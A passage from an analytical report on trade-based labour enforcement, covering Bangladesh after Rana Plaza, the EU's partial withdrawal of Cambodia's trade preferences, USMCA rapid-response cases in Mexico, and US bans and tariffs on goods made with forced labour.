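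These findings suggest that compliance need not ruin a factory, but they do not show that it pays for itself. A well-run factory may both treat workers better and survive longer, and an owner who expects to close has no reason to invest in ventilation or fire exits. A 2015 survey in Cambodia has a similar problem. Workers reported more improvement at factories that received advice as well as inspections, but the managers who accepted advice may already have been more willing to change.

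### Bangladesh: a small penalty and a binding contract

The United States tried a different method on Bangladesh in 2013, threatening to take away existing access. On 24 April the Rana Plaza building, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. In June the United States suspended Bangladesh's trade preferences, as American unions had been asking it to do since 2007.

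The penalty missed the industry responsible for the collapse, because US preferences had never covered clothing, which made up most of Bangladesh's exports. The preferences applied to about $35 million of goods a year, such as ceramics, tobacco and sports equipment, out of nearly $5 billion that Bangladesh sold to the United States. The companies that lost them had nothing to do with the collapse, and tariffs on clothing did not change.

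Bangladesh amended its labour law in July 2013 and began to register many more garment unions. The suspension may have contributed by embarrassing the government and raising fears that the EU would follow. The EU could have done far more damage, because it was the largest market for Bangladeshi clothing and let that clothing in duty-free. But the collapse had already put the government under intense pressure at home and abroad, and the two influences cannot be separated.

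The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh better explains safety inside the factories. Clothing brands and global union federations began signing this contract in May 2013. More than 200 brands joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected each factory and published reports with repair deadlines. The brands had to help make the repairs affordable and stop buying from any supplier that refused to make them. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and one brand settled such a case in 2018 for $2.3 million.

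By 2018 the Accord reported that factories had corrected more than four-fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections, such as missing fire doors and overloaded columns. Such repairs are easier to verify than respect for unions. The timing and content of the repairs match the Accord's inspections much more closely than they match the US suspension. A garment factory could lose its main customers under the Accord but lost nothing from the US suspension. The United States had not restored the preferences when its whole scheme lapsed at the end of 2020.

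### The EU's partial withdrawal from Cambodia

The EU had a much larger market to withhold from Cambodia. Since 2001 it had charged no duty on Cambodian goods other than arms, and its imports from Cambodia had grown to €4.6 billion by 2019. In February 2019 it began a procedure to withdraw this preference. A year later it decided to restore normal tariffs on sugar, travel goods and some clothing and footwear from 12 August 2020. The decision covered about one-fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, or €1 billion a year, according to EUbusiness's *EU limits Cambodia's preferential access to EU market over human rights* (2020).

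Tanaka (2021), in *The European Union's Withdrawal of Trade Preferences for Cambodia*, estimates the effect by comparing Cambodian clothing and footwear products that lost the preference with those that kept it. This removes the effect of the pandemic as long as it affected both groups equally. EU imports of the affected goods rose by 34% in July 2020, as exporters rushed to ship goods before the tariff began, and were 34% lower from August onwards. Tanaka estimates that each 1% that tariffs add to the price reduces imports by 4.2%. At that rate, the EU's usual 12% tariff on clothing would reduce imports by nearly 40%.

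Some of the later fall occurred only because exporters had shipped goods early, and Tanaka's data end in March 2021. If factories switched to products that were still duty-free, the comparison also overstates Cambodia's total loss. Still, Cambodian producers and workers bore most of the cost. The affected products made up only about 2% of what the EU imported in those categories, so European buyers could easily find other suppliers.

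Nobody has a reliable count of the jobs lost. Before the withdrawal, one forecast was that nearly 225,000 jobs could be lost in clothing alone, but COVID-19 then cut orders everywhere, as The Cambodia Daily's *Cambodia Between COVID-19 and EBA Withdrawal* noted. The industry has since recovered. In November 2026, Xinhua's *Cambodia, EU launch clean energy push for garment, footwear, travel goods industry* reported that it employed about 1.1 million people and had exported $14.4 billion of goods in the first ten months of the year, 7.4% more than a year earlier.

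Cambodia's government changed little. It amended its union law in 2020 while the threat was pending, but the International Trade Union Confederation said in *Partial withdrawal of EU's Everything But Arms trade preference* that the reform still fell short of ILO standards and that the authorities were still charging union leaders. The EU's information service, GSP Hub, found in *Cambodia* that concerns about union rights remained and that the July 2023 election had excluded important parts of the opposition.

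The EU's demands help explain this failure. Its main complaints were that Cambodia had dissolved the largest opposition party, closed independent media and restricted civic groups. The ruling party would have risked losing power by giving way, which made *c*, the cost of complying, far larger than for any labour reform. Employers could not win back the preference by treating workers better, because the EU particularly wanted progress on civil and political rights.

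The EU will have another opportunity to set conditions before it grants Cambodia trade benefits. Its ambassador said that Cambodia would keep duty-free access until 2032 and could then apply for the GSP+ trade scheme, according to Kiripost's *EU Says Cambodia Can Apply for GSP+ Trade Benefits After LDC Graduation*. To qualify, Cambodia would have to meet international standards on governance, labour and the environment.

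### Why a reward in steps works differently

Whether an all-or-nothing threat works depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Suppose a country's factories meet 50% of the items on an inspection checklist, and each further percentage point costs $1 million. If the country will lose a $25 million preference unless it reaches 80%, it must spend $30 million to keep $25 million, so it does nothing. If the importing country instead grants the same $25 million in steps, at $1.25 million for each of the first 20 points above 50%, each point is worth more than it costs, and compliance rises to 70%.

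A threat with a threshold of 70% would have produced the same improvement, but the importing country would need to know roughly how much compliance costs to choose that threshold. It can be less precise if it offers a reward in steps. Refusing the reward also does little damage. Refusing an extra 3% of quota does not close factories, whereas withdrawing a preference can put the workers it is meant to protect out of a job. Governments therefore hesitate to withdraw preferences, and the countries they threaten know this.

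The Cambodian bonus was less exact than this example, because American officials used their judgement instead of a formula and could move the benchmarks. It also relied on quotas, which made extra access scarce and therefore valuable. Most trade preferences, by contrast, let in any quantity of goods, so the importing country has nothing more to offer once it has removed the tariff. Licences for AI chips can create scarcity similar to that created by quotas.

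The EU's partial withdrawal also avoided an all-or-nothing penalty, but it varied the penalty by product rather than conduct. A handbag factory lost its preference even if it had a clean inspection record, and a factory with a bad record could keep its preference if it made shirts that the withdrawal didn't cover. A 2008 US law tied access more closely to conduct. It made duty-free entry for Haitian clothing depend on factories joining an ILO inspection programme, and it let the United States withdraw the benefit from an individual factory that persistently failed to comply.

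## The USMCA mechanism that targets single factories

Many Mexican workers have started factory jobs where a union had already signed a contract on their behalf. They had not voted for the union, and some did not know it existed. Critics call these agreements protection contracts because they protect the employer from a union that would really bargain.

Labour advocates trace the practice to the 1940s. *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement* (Bown and Claussen, 2024) describes how officials, employers and "official" unions worked together to prevent strikes and hold down wages, partly to attract foreign investment. Many of these unions belonged to the Confederation of Mexican Workers (CTM), an ally of the party that governed Mexico until 2000. The system survived that party's defeat. Independent unions won footholds at Nissan, Volkswagen and some universities,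 but they remained few and weak, according to a chapter on the mechanism from the US think tank Brookings (2026).

Protection contracts violated ILO Convention 87, on freedom of association, but they spread for decades after Mexico ratified it in 1950. They also mattered to American unions, because they weakened Mexican workers' bargaining power and so helped keep wages low. When the United States began to renegotiate the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 2017, wages in Mexico were about a fifth of the US level in car assembly and about an eighth in car parts. Lower productivity also explained some of that gap.

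### How Mexico came to change its law

In 2009 Mexican and international unions complained to the ILO about protection contracts. The ILO's Committee of Experts returned to the subject repeatedly over the following years, but the system stayed in place. The Obama administration raised similar concerns in 2015 and 2016, during talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a planned trade agreement among twelve countries. Mexico's president, Enrique Peña Nieto, made labour reform part of his own programme of "everyday justice" rather than openly resisting, and in 2017 Mexico amended its constitution to strengthen workers' right to choose their unions.

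President Trump withdrew the United States from the Pacific agreement in January 2017, and Mexico's progress on labour reform stalled until the NAFTA talks revived it. The United States put tariffs on Mexican steel and aluminium in June 2018 and threatened tariffs on cars, a far larger trade. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, elected president of Mexico that July, wanted a deal before he took office in December. Mexico ratified Convention 98, on the right to organise and bargain, in November 2018. In May 2019 it passed the labour law that the draft USMCA required.

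Under the 2019 law, workers elect union leaders and approve contracts by secret ballot. New labour courts hear disputes, and a federal centre outside the president's control registers unions and contracts. Unions also had to put every existing contract to a "legitimation vote" by 1 May 2023.

The ILO probably contributed mainly by documenting the problem and stating what freedom of association required, which gave later negotiators demands to make. But eight years passed between the complaint and the constitutional change, and Mexico acted only after a trading partner had taken up the same demands. Reform also stalled after the US withdrawal in 2017, and there had been no comparable reform in more than twenty years under NAFTA's weaker side agreement on labour, so trade pressure seems to have mattered.

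The USMCA's effect on Mexican labour law is harder to separate from that of Mexico's own politics. López Obrador, whose left-wing party had its own reasons to weaken the old unions, won his election during the trade talks. Independent unionists had been campaigning for these changes for decades. My best guess is that Mexico would have passed some reform after 2018 without the USMCA, but later and with less detail about secret ballots and independent registration.

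By the deadline, workers had approved 17,098 of an estimated 139,000 contracts. The approved contracts covered about 4 million of Mexico's 4.6 million union members, leaving an average of about five members for each of the others. Many of those others must have existed only on paper. But some workers who approved a contract still had no real union. Brookings finds that undemocratic unions manipulated the new system and still hold power in most unionised workplaces.

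### From petition to penalty

The version of the USMCA that the three governments first agreed in 2018 had no procedure against individual factories. Democrats won control of the US House of Representatives that November and refused to approve the deal without stronger enforcement. They had just seen the United States lose a nine-year labour case against Guatemala. In December 2019 they agreed with the Trump administration and Mexico to add the rapid response mechanism, and the AFL-CIO endorsed the revised deal. The House passed it by 385 to 41.

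A US case against a Mexican workplace can go through six steps.

1. **Petition.** Any person, group or government can ask the United States to act. Workers can also report a violation anonymously by phone or online, and US officials can open a case themselves. The workplace must be in manufacturing, services or mining, and its products must be traded between the two countries or compete with products that are.
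2. **US review.** A committee led by the Department of Labor and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) has 30 days to decide whether there is "sufficient, credible evidence" that the employer has denied workers the right to organise or bargain.
3. **Mexican review.** If there is, USTR asks Mexico to review the case. Mexico has 10 days to agree and 45 days from the request to finish. In the meantime the United States can suspend the final settlement of customs duties on the workplace's goods, so that importers do not know what they will owe.
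4. **Remediation plan.** If Mexico also finds a denial of rights, the two governments consult for ten days on how to correct it. A plan may include a new union election, outside observers, or reinstatement and back pay for dismissed workers.
5. **Panel.** If the governments disagree, they can take the case to a panel of independent labour experts.
6. **Penalty.** If the panel finds a denial of rights, the United States can withdraw tariff preferences from that workplace's goods or impose other penalties on them. It can block the goods altogether after repeated violations.

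The mechanism's early steps are quick. On 13 May 2026, a miners' union petitioned about dismissals at Newmont's Peñasquito mine in Zacatecas. The United States asked Mexico for a review on 12 June, the last of the 30 days allowed, and suspended settlement of the mine's customs accounts (USTR, *United States Seeks Mexico’s Review of Alleged Denial of Workers’ Rights*, 2026). In the Guatemala case, formal consultations began more than two years after the unions complained.

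How much a company stands to lose depends on what it makes. The normal US tariff on pickup trucks is 25%, so losing the tariff preference on a $40,000 truck would cost $10,000. Bown and Claussen cite a 2016 estimate that cheaper Mexican labour saved carmakers an average of $674 per car. Suppose that accepting a genuine union wiped out that saving. In the inequality *c* < *p* × *q* × *L*, *c* would be $674 and *L* would be $10,000 for each truck, so the company would do better to accept the union if *p* × *q*, the chance of detection and punishment, were above about 7%.

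A parts supplier may have much less to lose, because normal tariffs on many car parts are far lower than on trucks and some suppliers sell most of their output to another factory in Mexico. Bown and Claussen think it is unclear whether the United States would try to penalise parts that reach it inside another company's car.

### General Motors at Silao

General Motors' factory in Silao, in central Mexico, has about 6,500 employees and builds Chevrolet and GMC pickup trucks. A CTM affiliate held the union contract. In spring 2021, workers were due to hold a legitimation vote on whether to keep the contract, and the US government received reports of irregularities through its hotline. On 12 May the United States opened a case on its own initiative, making its first request to Mexico under the mechanism.

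The two governments announced a remediation plan in July. Workers voted again in August and rejected the contract, and the governments declared the case closed on 22 September, 133 days after the US request. But the workers had no new union until February 2022, when SINTTIA, an independent union, won an election in which 5,478 people voted. It signed a contract in May 2022 with a first-year pay rise of 8.5% and negotiated another 10% in March 2023.

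The two pay rises together came to about 19%. Prices rose by 7.4% in 2021 and 7.8% in 2022, so if those are the right years to compare, real pay went up by about 3%. The workers also gained a union they could vote out if it did badly.

The mechanism made a fair vote more likely by giving both General Motors and the Mexican government a strong reason to prevent another failure. It did not organise the workers, and their right to vote came from the 2019 law. Silao was close to an ideal case for this kind of pressure because the company was famous in the United States, the tariff was high and the remedy was an election that observers could watch.

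### What the cases have produced

In September 2026, El Economista's *Mecanismo Laboral del T-MEC triplica sus tiempos y acumula récord histórico* (2026) counted 48 cases.

| Year opened | Cases | Days to close |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 62 and 133 |
| 2022 | 3 | 6 to 87 |
| 2023 | 13 | 44 to 371 (excluding two rejected cases) |
| 2024 | 11 | up to 580 |
| 2025 | 14 | up to 353 |
| 2026, to September | 5 | none closed |

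About half of the 2025 cases were still open and will raise the maximum when they close, so the apparent improvement after 2024 is misleading. Employer interference in union affairs was the most common allegation, with 35 mentions, followed by dismissals for union activity, with 27. Mexico's labour ministry had counted 52 cases by 12 November, 33 of them closed, according to La Capital's *STPS defiende avances del T-MEC y rechaza interpretación de casos* (2026). US totals are lower, partly because Mexico's appear to include cases that Canada brought under its own version of the mechanism.

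Brookings counted 42 cases in early 2026 and reports that the governments had concluded 32 by August 2025. In 11 of these, workers gained a new union, or a new or revised contract. The US government estimated that about 42,000 workers had benefited by January 2025. A later count from USTR put the figure at nearly 45,000 and back pay and benefits at over $6 million, or about $130 per worker. Most of these workers therefore gained something other than a large payment, such as a fair union election. Payments were much larger at Tridonex, a car-parts factory in Matamoros. The company paid at least 154 dismissed workers severance and six months' back pay, and the back pay alone came to more than $600,000, according to USTR (2024).

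Dismissed workers were reinstated in nearly two-thirds of the mechanism's cases concluded by mid-2025, according to a review of 37 cases by Rethink Trade, a programme of the American Economic Liberties Project. But the project's summary, *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025), reports that most cases opened since 2023 had not led to a new union or contract. Rethink Trade had helped bring some of the early petitions, so it had no obvious reason to play down the results.

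The decline may reflect the choice of cases more than the mechanism itself. Bown and Claussen point out that the first cases attracted so much political attention that they needed a high chance of success. Once unions had used the mechanism at the most promising factories, they would move on to harder ones.

Half of the 32 concluded cases ended as "resolved during review", meaning the governments were satisfied before agreeing on a formal plan. The agreement does not make clear whether such a case counts as a first violation when the United States later considers a heavier penalty. An employer who reinstates a few workers in time might therefore keep a clean record. Rethink Trade wants the governments to count these cases as violations.

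### Have wages risen?

By September 2024, unions had used the mechanism in 19 cases in the car industry and won eight major contracts covering 21,348 workers. The average pay rise was 8.5% while inflation was 5.5%, so real pay rose by about 2.8%.

None of these wage figures is compared with wages at similar factories that had no case. The figures also leave out factories where workers failed to get a contract. Pay was also rising for other reasons. *De las quejas laborales a los salarios* (2026), an opinion article in El Financiero, notes that Mexico's minimum wage had nearly tripled in real terms, which could push up pay even for workers who earned more than the minimum.

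Workers at Saint-Gobain's car-glass factory in Morelos voted in an independent union in September 2022. Unions petitioned the United States the next month, but it decided that no violation was continuing and did not open a case. In March 2023 the new union won a 9% pay rise, slightly more than the average at factories where the United States did open a case. This is a single factory, and the petition itself may have worried the company, but the result suggests that much of the gain in pay comes from having a real union, however the workers get one.

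A survey described by LeClercq (2025) in *The USMCA Rapid Response Mechanism* compared car-industry workers at factories with and without a case. It asked about their knowledge and attitudes, not their wages. At factories with a case, 70% of workers knew of the mechanism, compared with 21% at the others. When interviewers explained it to workers at factories without a case, slightly less than half said they would be willing to use it.

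These answers matter because most of the benefit of a penalty should come from employers who behave better to avoid it, and employers have less to fear if their workers do not know they can complain. Still, Brookings suggests that fear of a case helped an independent union to organise a 3M factory in San Luis Potosí, where nobody used the mechanism. Unions also file most petitions, so an employer may have reason to worry even if few of its workers have heard of the procedure. But in early 2024 Bown and Claussen found that the data showed little about whether the mechanism deterred anyone.

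Mexico has more than five million manufacturing workers, and the 42,000 who had benefited by January 2025 are less than 1% of them. If the 21,348 workers with new car-industry contracts each gained 2.8%, the average manufacturing wage would rise by about 0.01%, too little for any national survey to detect. The lack of a visible effect on national wages is therefore no evidence that the cases failed. It suggests, though, that employers without a case have not raised pay much in response to the threat of one. Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers said the efforts so far had not changed "the reality on the ground in any significant way" for Mexico's working class.

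Some workers could also lose their jobs because of higher pay. A union can raise wages without much loss of employment if the employer had been using its power in the local labour market to hold them below what the work was worth. Otherwise, the factory may hire fewer people, or the company may move production to a country where no such mechanism applies. Bown and Claussen raise this possibility but do not find evidence that it has happened on a large scale.

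### When employers and old unions resist

VU Manufacturing, a US company that made interior car parts in Piedras Negras, closed its factory without complying with the remediation plan for its workers' labour rights. The workers voted in an independent union in August 2022, but the union soon complained that the company was bargaining in bad faith. The United States opened a second case in January 2023, and the governments agreed on the plan in March. The company announced the closure that October. Brookings reports that the company had been facing bankruptcy before the first petition, so the cases may not have caused the closure. Even the threat of a high tariff puts little pressure on a company that already expects to shut down.

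The old unions can also resist. At Tridonex, CTM's affiliate allegedly hired men to intimidate voters and paid people 500 pesos for a photograph of a ballot marked in its favour. It lost the election in February 2022 but appealed as far as Mexico's Supreme Court and kept the contract for another year. The deadlines that the mechanism sets for governments do not apply to Mexican courts.

Some workers have lost their jobs for giving evidence. Teksid, a maker of engine parts, fired seven workers after a US labour attaché interviewed them, and did not rehire them even under the remediation plan. If such firings became common, fewer people would testify and *p* would fall.

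In other cases the problem returned or the remedy did too little. The United States brought a case in 2023 against Yazaki, a Japanese parts maker in León, over irregularities in a vote on its union contract. It opened another in November 2025 over a Yazaki facility in the same city. Rethink Trade finds that two common remedies, training on union rights and a company's written promise to stay neutral, did not always produce lasting changes, citing, for example, a panel's report on the call-centre company Atento Servicios.

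### San Martín and the limits of the mechanism

The United States lost the first case it took to a panel. In June 2023 it asked Mexico to review Grupo México's San Martín mine in Zacatecas, where the miners' union accused the company of breaking its strike and bargaining with an unauthorised group of workers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Mexico Will Address Labor Violations at Auto Facility*, Mexico said that the conflict had begun in July 2007, before the USMCA, and that Mexican courts should decide it. The United States requested a panel that August, and in 2024 the panel decided that it had no jurisdiction.

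Mexico had made the same argument about Tridonex in 2021, but the United States reached an agreement directly with the factory's owner, Philadelphia-based Cardone. Nearly all the early cases, like this one, involved subsidiaries of foreign companies. Grupo México, a large Mexican conglomerate, seems to have felt less pressure to settle.

Farm workers cannot use the mechanism, although Mexico exports a great deal of food to the United States. In September 2026, Canadian and Mexican unions asked for farm workers to be included (Trade Justice Network, *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections*, 2026). They also want the mechanism to cover child labour, forced labour, discrimination and unsafe work, and to apply fully to the United States and Canada.

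Mexico and the United States can each use the mechanism against workplaces in the other country, but Mexico can do so only if the US employer is already subject to an enforced order of the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles union disputes. A petition can be enough to bring a case against a Mexican employer. Mexico has never brought a case against a US workplace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026), and no such mechanism exists between the United States and Canada.

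Mexico may have accepted these terms mainly because it feared US tariffs. Bown and Claussen suggest another possible reason: a government that wants reform may fear that it will later give in to employers and the old unions, and outside enforcement makes it harder to back down. If that was part of the motive, the mechanism has worked partly because Mexico's government wanted it to, and it might work less well against a government that did not.

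Employers have reason to complain about due process. The United States can suspend settlement of a factory's customs accounts after hearing from its accusers and before Mexico has investigated. The case is between the two governments, so the company whose goods are at risk is not a party to it. Mexico had completed 49 investigations by November 2026 and found no sign of a violation in 14 of them, or 29%. Some of those 14 petitions may still have been valid, because employers may have corrected a problem before the inspectors finished, or Mexico may have been too lenient. But some innocent companies have probably had their accounts suspended. The governments could reduce such errors by demanding more evidence at the start, but a dismissed organiser would then wait longer for reinstatement.

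Mexico's government has also asked the United States to provide more evidence and to use the mechanism only as a last resort. *CROM pide replantear el Mecanismo de Respuesta Rápida del T-MEC* (Godina, 2026) reports that CROM, one of Mexico's traditional union confederations, accuses independent and "even radical" unions of overusing the mechanism. CROM has a stake in the dispute because independent unions use the mechanism to replace established ones. Unions on the other side complain that the process is not open enough. Rethink Trade had to file a freedom-of-information request to learn that these unions and their allies had filed 56 petitions in the first five years. The US government does not publish its reasons for rejecting a petition, so unions cannot learn from their failures.

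### Paying for enforcement

The US Congress provided $180 million over four years to help Mexico carry out its labour reform and another $30 million over eight years to monitor compliance. The money helped build the new courts and the contract registry, train inspectors and tell workers about their rights. It also paid for five Department of Labor officials in Mexico. The total is far more than the roughly $6 million workers received in back pay, but the new institutions serve the whole country, including workplaces the mechanism does not cover.

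The Trump administration has since ended labour assistance projects in Mexico and reduced funding for groups such as the Solidarity Center, which trains independent unions, though it announced $23 million for labour law enforcement in Mexico in 2026. Mexico reduced its own enforcement funding in 2025, and experts quoted in El Economista's *Revisión del T-MEC* (2026) warned that shortages of money and staff were limiting the reform.

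The United States has continued to bring cases, filing 20 between January 2025 and late October 2026, according to Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026). It has kept the threat of sanctions while reducing its help. This may work where the only obstacle is a factory owner who is unwilling to recognise a union, but it is less likely to work where a labour court has so few judges that it takes years to confirm an election result.

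### The 2026 review

The USMCA requires the three governments to review it after six years and decide whether to extend it for another sixteen. At the first review, in July 2026, Mexico and Canada supported renewal, but the United States refused to renew "in its current form". The agreement, including the rapid response mechanism, remains in force until 2036, and the governments will review it every year until they renew it or it expires.

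Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, named better enforcement of Mexico's labour law among his priorities in 2025, and the two governments discussed labour again in July 2026. But in public they have argued mostly about tariffs, including a new 10% US tariff over Canada's and Mexico's weak enforcement of bans on goods made with forced labour. Mendoza (2026) reports in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* that the United States now also taxes about $20 billion of Canadian goods at 50%. In late October, Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said the talks had made progress but had not produced an agreement on US tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars (Xinhua, *Mexico working on trade talks ahead of U.S. midterm elections*, 2026).

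These tariffs weaken the mechanism's incentive. A car factory pays them whatever its labour record, so the duty-free access it could lose for mistreating workers is worth less. Uncertainty about renewal has a similar effect on new investment, because a company unsure of its access after 2036 has less reason to pay to keep it. However, the yearly reviews give the US government a regular opportunity to ask Mexico for stronger labour enforcement, much as the twice-yearly consultations did with Cambodia. To do so, it would have to put labour ahead of some of its other demands.

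Trump and Sheinbaum met in November, and Greer described the talks with Mexico as very good (Rojo, 2026, *Greer destaca positiva reunión de Trump con Sheinbaum*). In early December, Greer said the three countries might reach an interim deal at the coming G20 summit, though technical negotiations could continue afterwards (EconoTimes, 2026, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*).

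## Bans and tariffs on goods made with forced labour

The USMCA's rapid response mechanism works only because Mexico agreed to it. A ban on imports made with forced labour does not need the exporting country's consent, because the importing country enforces it at its own border. The ILO defines forced labour as work that people have not volunteered for and do under threat of a penalty. This covers the porters taken by Myanmar's army and, in many cases, migrants who cannot leave a factory until they have paid off a debt.

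### How the US ban works

Section 307 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 bans imports made wholly or partly by forced, convict or indentured labour, including that of children (Freedom Fund, 2023). Until 2016 the law exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity, and officials rarely enforced the ban.

Anyone can send an allegation of forced labour to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). If the evidence reasonably indicates forced labour, CBP issues a withhold release order, under which ports detain the goods, usually those of one named producer. The importer can send a detained shipment to another country, or has three months to prove that it involved no forced labour. If CBP later finds probable cause, which is a higher standard, it publishes a formal finding and can seize the goods. To get an order lifted, the producer must show that it has ended the abuse.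 CBP judges this largely by the ILO's indicators of forced labour, such as debt bondage, withheld wages and confiscated passports.

Unlike the United States in its dispute with Guatemala, CBP does not have to win a case before it acts. This makes the ban fast but mistakes more likely. In September 2025 the US Court of International Trade threw out a finding against Kingtom, an aluminium producer in the Dominican Republic. According to Crowell & Moring's *CIT Vacates CBP Forced Labor Finding Against Aluminum Importer* (2025), CBP had published its conclusions without citing specific evidence for them.

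### Malaysia's glove makers

Malaysia makes most of the world's rubber gloves. In 2020 the US Department of Labor estimated that 42,500 migrants in the industry, mainly from Bangladesh, India, Myanmar and Nepal, faced high recruitment fees, according to Rubber Journal Asia's *Malaysian rubber gloves listed as produced by "forced labour"*. Many had borrowed to pay recruitment agents and could not afford to leave until they repaid the loans.

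On 15 July 2020 CBP began detaining gloves made by Top Glove, the largest producer. The company soon hired Impactt, a British consultancy, to look for the ILO's indicators of forced labour in its factories and check quarterly whether it had corrected the problems, as the Department of Labor's *Top Glove WRO and Subsequent Modification* describes. CBP issued a formal finding in March 2021 and lifted the ban that September. By then Top Glove had paid its workers more than $30 million, mostly to refund recruitment fees, and had improved their housing.

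Top Glove was also under pressure in Malaysia, where a large COVID-19 outbreak in its dormitories in late 2020 led prosecutors to charge it over workers' housing. But the repayments began within weeks of the order, and CBP had in practice required them before the company could sell in the United States again.

Top Glove could also easily afford them. The pandemic had raised glove prices, and the company made a profit of about $1.9 billion in the year to August 2021, so $30 million was less than 2% of that. In the inequality *c* < *p* × *q* × *L*, *c* was small, *L* was a large export market, and the company could end the penalty by its own actions. A supplier with thin margins might have looked for less demanding customers instead.

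CBP barred a second large producer, Supermax, in October 2021 (Lee, 2021, *US Bans Malaysian Company's Rubber Gloves on Forced Labor Concerns*). Two competitors that faced no order, Hartalega and Kossan, also repaid fees. Their repayments are better evidence of deterrence than anyone has yet found for the USMCA mechanism.

Later research suggests that the changes at least partly lasted. Modern Slavery PEC, a British research centre, reports that the industry introduced responsible recruitment programmes from 2022. Malaysia's government ratified the ILO's protocol on forced labour in March 2022, according to the ILO. But in July 2023 the ILO found that the industry still needed to strengthen labour rights and fair recruitment, as summarised in Free Malaysia Today's *ILO recommends changes to rubber glove industry working practices* (2023).

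Other producers have responded in the same way. CSIS's *A Global Forced Labor Import Regime Is Emerging* (2026) describes a Taiwanese bicycle maker that returned recruitment fees to current and former workers after a recent order. CBP says that workers at companies under its orders have recovered $85 million in wages and fees, and that since 2018 it has lifted its bans on 16 companies that it judged to have ended the abuse. The CSIS paper, which reports these figures, notes that outsiders have not verified every case and that workers' groups dispute at least one.

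Most producers have little reason to expect an order. CBP blocked $1.75 billion of goods over forced labour in the 2024 fiscal year, $160 million in 2025 and $70 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to *USTR "Section 301" Forced Labor Determinations Irreparably Flawed* (Gresser, 2026). The campaign group Walk Free estimates that the United States imports $169 billion of goods a year at risk of involving forced labour. Even in 2024, CBP stopped only about 1% of this. The true detection rate is higher because many at-risk goods involve no forced labour, but *p* is probably still low.

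The threat of a ban can also hurt the people it is meant to help. In 1993 Bangladesh's clothing industry dismissed tens of thousands of children because it expected the US Congress to pass a bill banning imports made with child labour. The bill never passed, but some of the children ended up in more exploitative work (Castro 2026, *Make the Forced Labor 301 Tariffs a Win for Workers*).

### Xinjiang: a ban against a state's own policy

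A glove maker can decide to repay its workers, but a factory in Xinjiang, in north-western China, may have no such choice because the government places workers in jobs. A paper on the website of the U.S. Court of International Trade cites reports that China has placed 2.6 million members of minority communities in farm and factory jobs, in Xinjiang and elsewhere, through programmes with clear signs of forced labour.

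The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which Congress passed in December 2021, reverses the burden of proof. Since June 2022, US Customs and Border Protection has presumed that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, involves forced labour. An importer can rebut this only with "clear and convincing" evidence. Such evidence is close to impossible to get for goods from Xinjiang, because independent auditors cannot work freely there. Most importers try instead to show that their goods contain nothing from the region. The US government left the list of companies unchanged from January 2025 until 31 July 2026, when it added 43.

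CSIS reports that by August 2025, companies in the solar, clothing, flooring and car industries had found other suppliers to comply with the law. But it also concludes that bans typically do not change workers' experience where the state imposes the forced labour.

Exporters can often comply by sorting their goods. Suppose a solar manufacturer buys half its silicon from Xinjiang and sells a fifth of its panels in the United States. It can make its panels for the US from the other half and keep buying as much from Xinjiang as before. In 2020 the region produced about 45% of the world's polysilicon, the material for most solar panels. At that share, sorting alone would work until countries with bans made up more than 55% of world demand. This is the best argument for persuading other countries to adopt bans.

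China ratified the ILO's two forced-labour conventions in August 2022, but the EU had also been asking it to do so during talks on an investment agreement. There is no good evidence that either the ratification or the US ban shrank the labour programmes. The ban does keep American companies from profiting from forced labour, which its supporters consider reason enough to have it.

### Uzbek cotton

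Uzbekistan's government, by contrast, ended a system of forced labour that it had run itself. Until the mid-2010s, officials sent more than a million people into the cotton fields each autumn, including students, teachers and doctors. Each province had a production quota, and officials could lose their jobs if they missed it.

A coalition of campaigners persuaded more than 300 brands and retailers to pledge not to use Uzbek cotton. The United States reviewed Uzbekistan's trade preferences over forced labour, and Gresser, who used to run the preference programme, calls that review "eventually successful". Uzbekistan let the ILO monitor the harvest for child labour in 2013. From 2015 the ILO also monitored adult forced labour for the World Bank, which was lending to Uzbek agriculture and could suspend its loans.

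Child labour in Uzbekistan's cotton harvest fell before adult forced labour, which fell mainly after Shavkat Mirziyoyev became president in 2016. His government called students, teachers and doctors back from the fields in 2017, raised pickers' pay and abolished the cotton quotas in 2020. The ILO estimated that the share of pickers who were coerced fell from about 13% in 2017 to 1% in 2021. In March 2022 it reported that systematic forced labour had ended, and campaigners called off their boycott of Uzbek cotton that month.

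The boycott had been running for years before most of these changes happened, so it was not enough by itself. It mattered more once a new president wanted foreign investment and customers for Uzbek textiles. The ILO's surveys then gave the government a way to prove progress to buyers who had no reason to trust its own claims. Higher pay also led more people to pick cotton willingly.

Neighbouring Turkmenistan shows how much the effect of this pressure depended on the government. The same campaigners run a boycott of Turkmen cotton, and the United States has blocked imports of the cotton since 2018, but the state still forces people to pick it.

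### The tariffs of July 2026

In 2026 the United States began to penalise governments that do not themselves ban imports made with forced labour. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets USTR respond to foreign practices that are unreasonable and burden American commerce. According to USTR (2026), it opened investigations into 60 economies on 12 March. On 2 June it found that all 60 had failed to impose and effectively enforce such a ban. It announced tariffs on 23 July, and they took effect the next day.

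The tariff is 10% on goods from economies that have a full or partial ban, or have promised one in a trade agreement with the United States, and 12.5% on goods from the others. A country's own use of forced labour does not affect its rate. The tariffs exempt many goods, including those that qualify for duty-free entry under the USMCA.

In June, USTR proposed the lower rate for 14 economies. Honduras, India, Jordan, Sri Lanka, and Trinidad and Tobago joined them in July, after Jordan promised a ban and the other four adopted bans.

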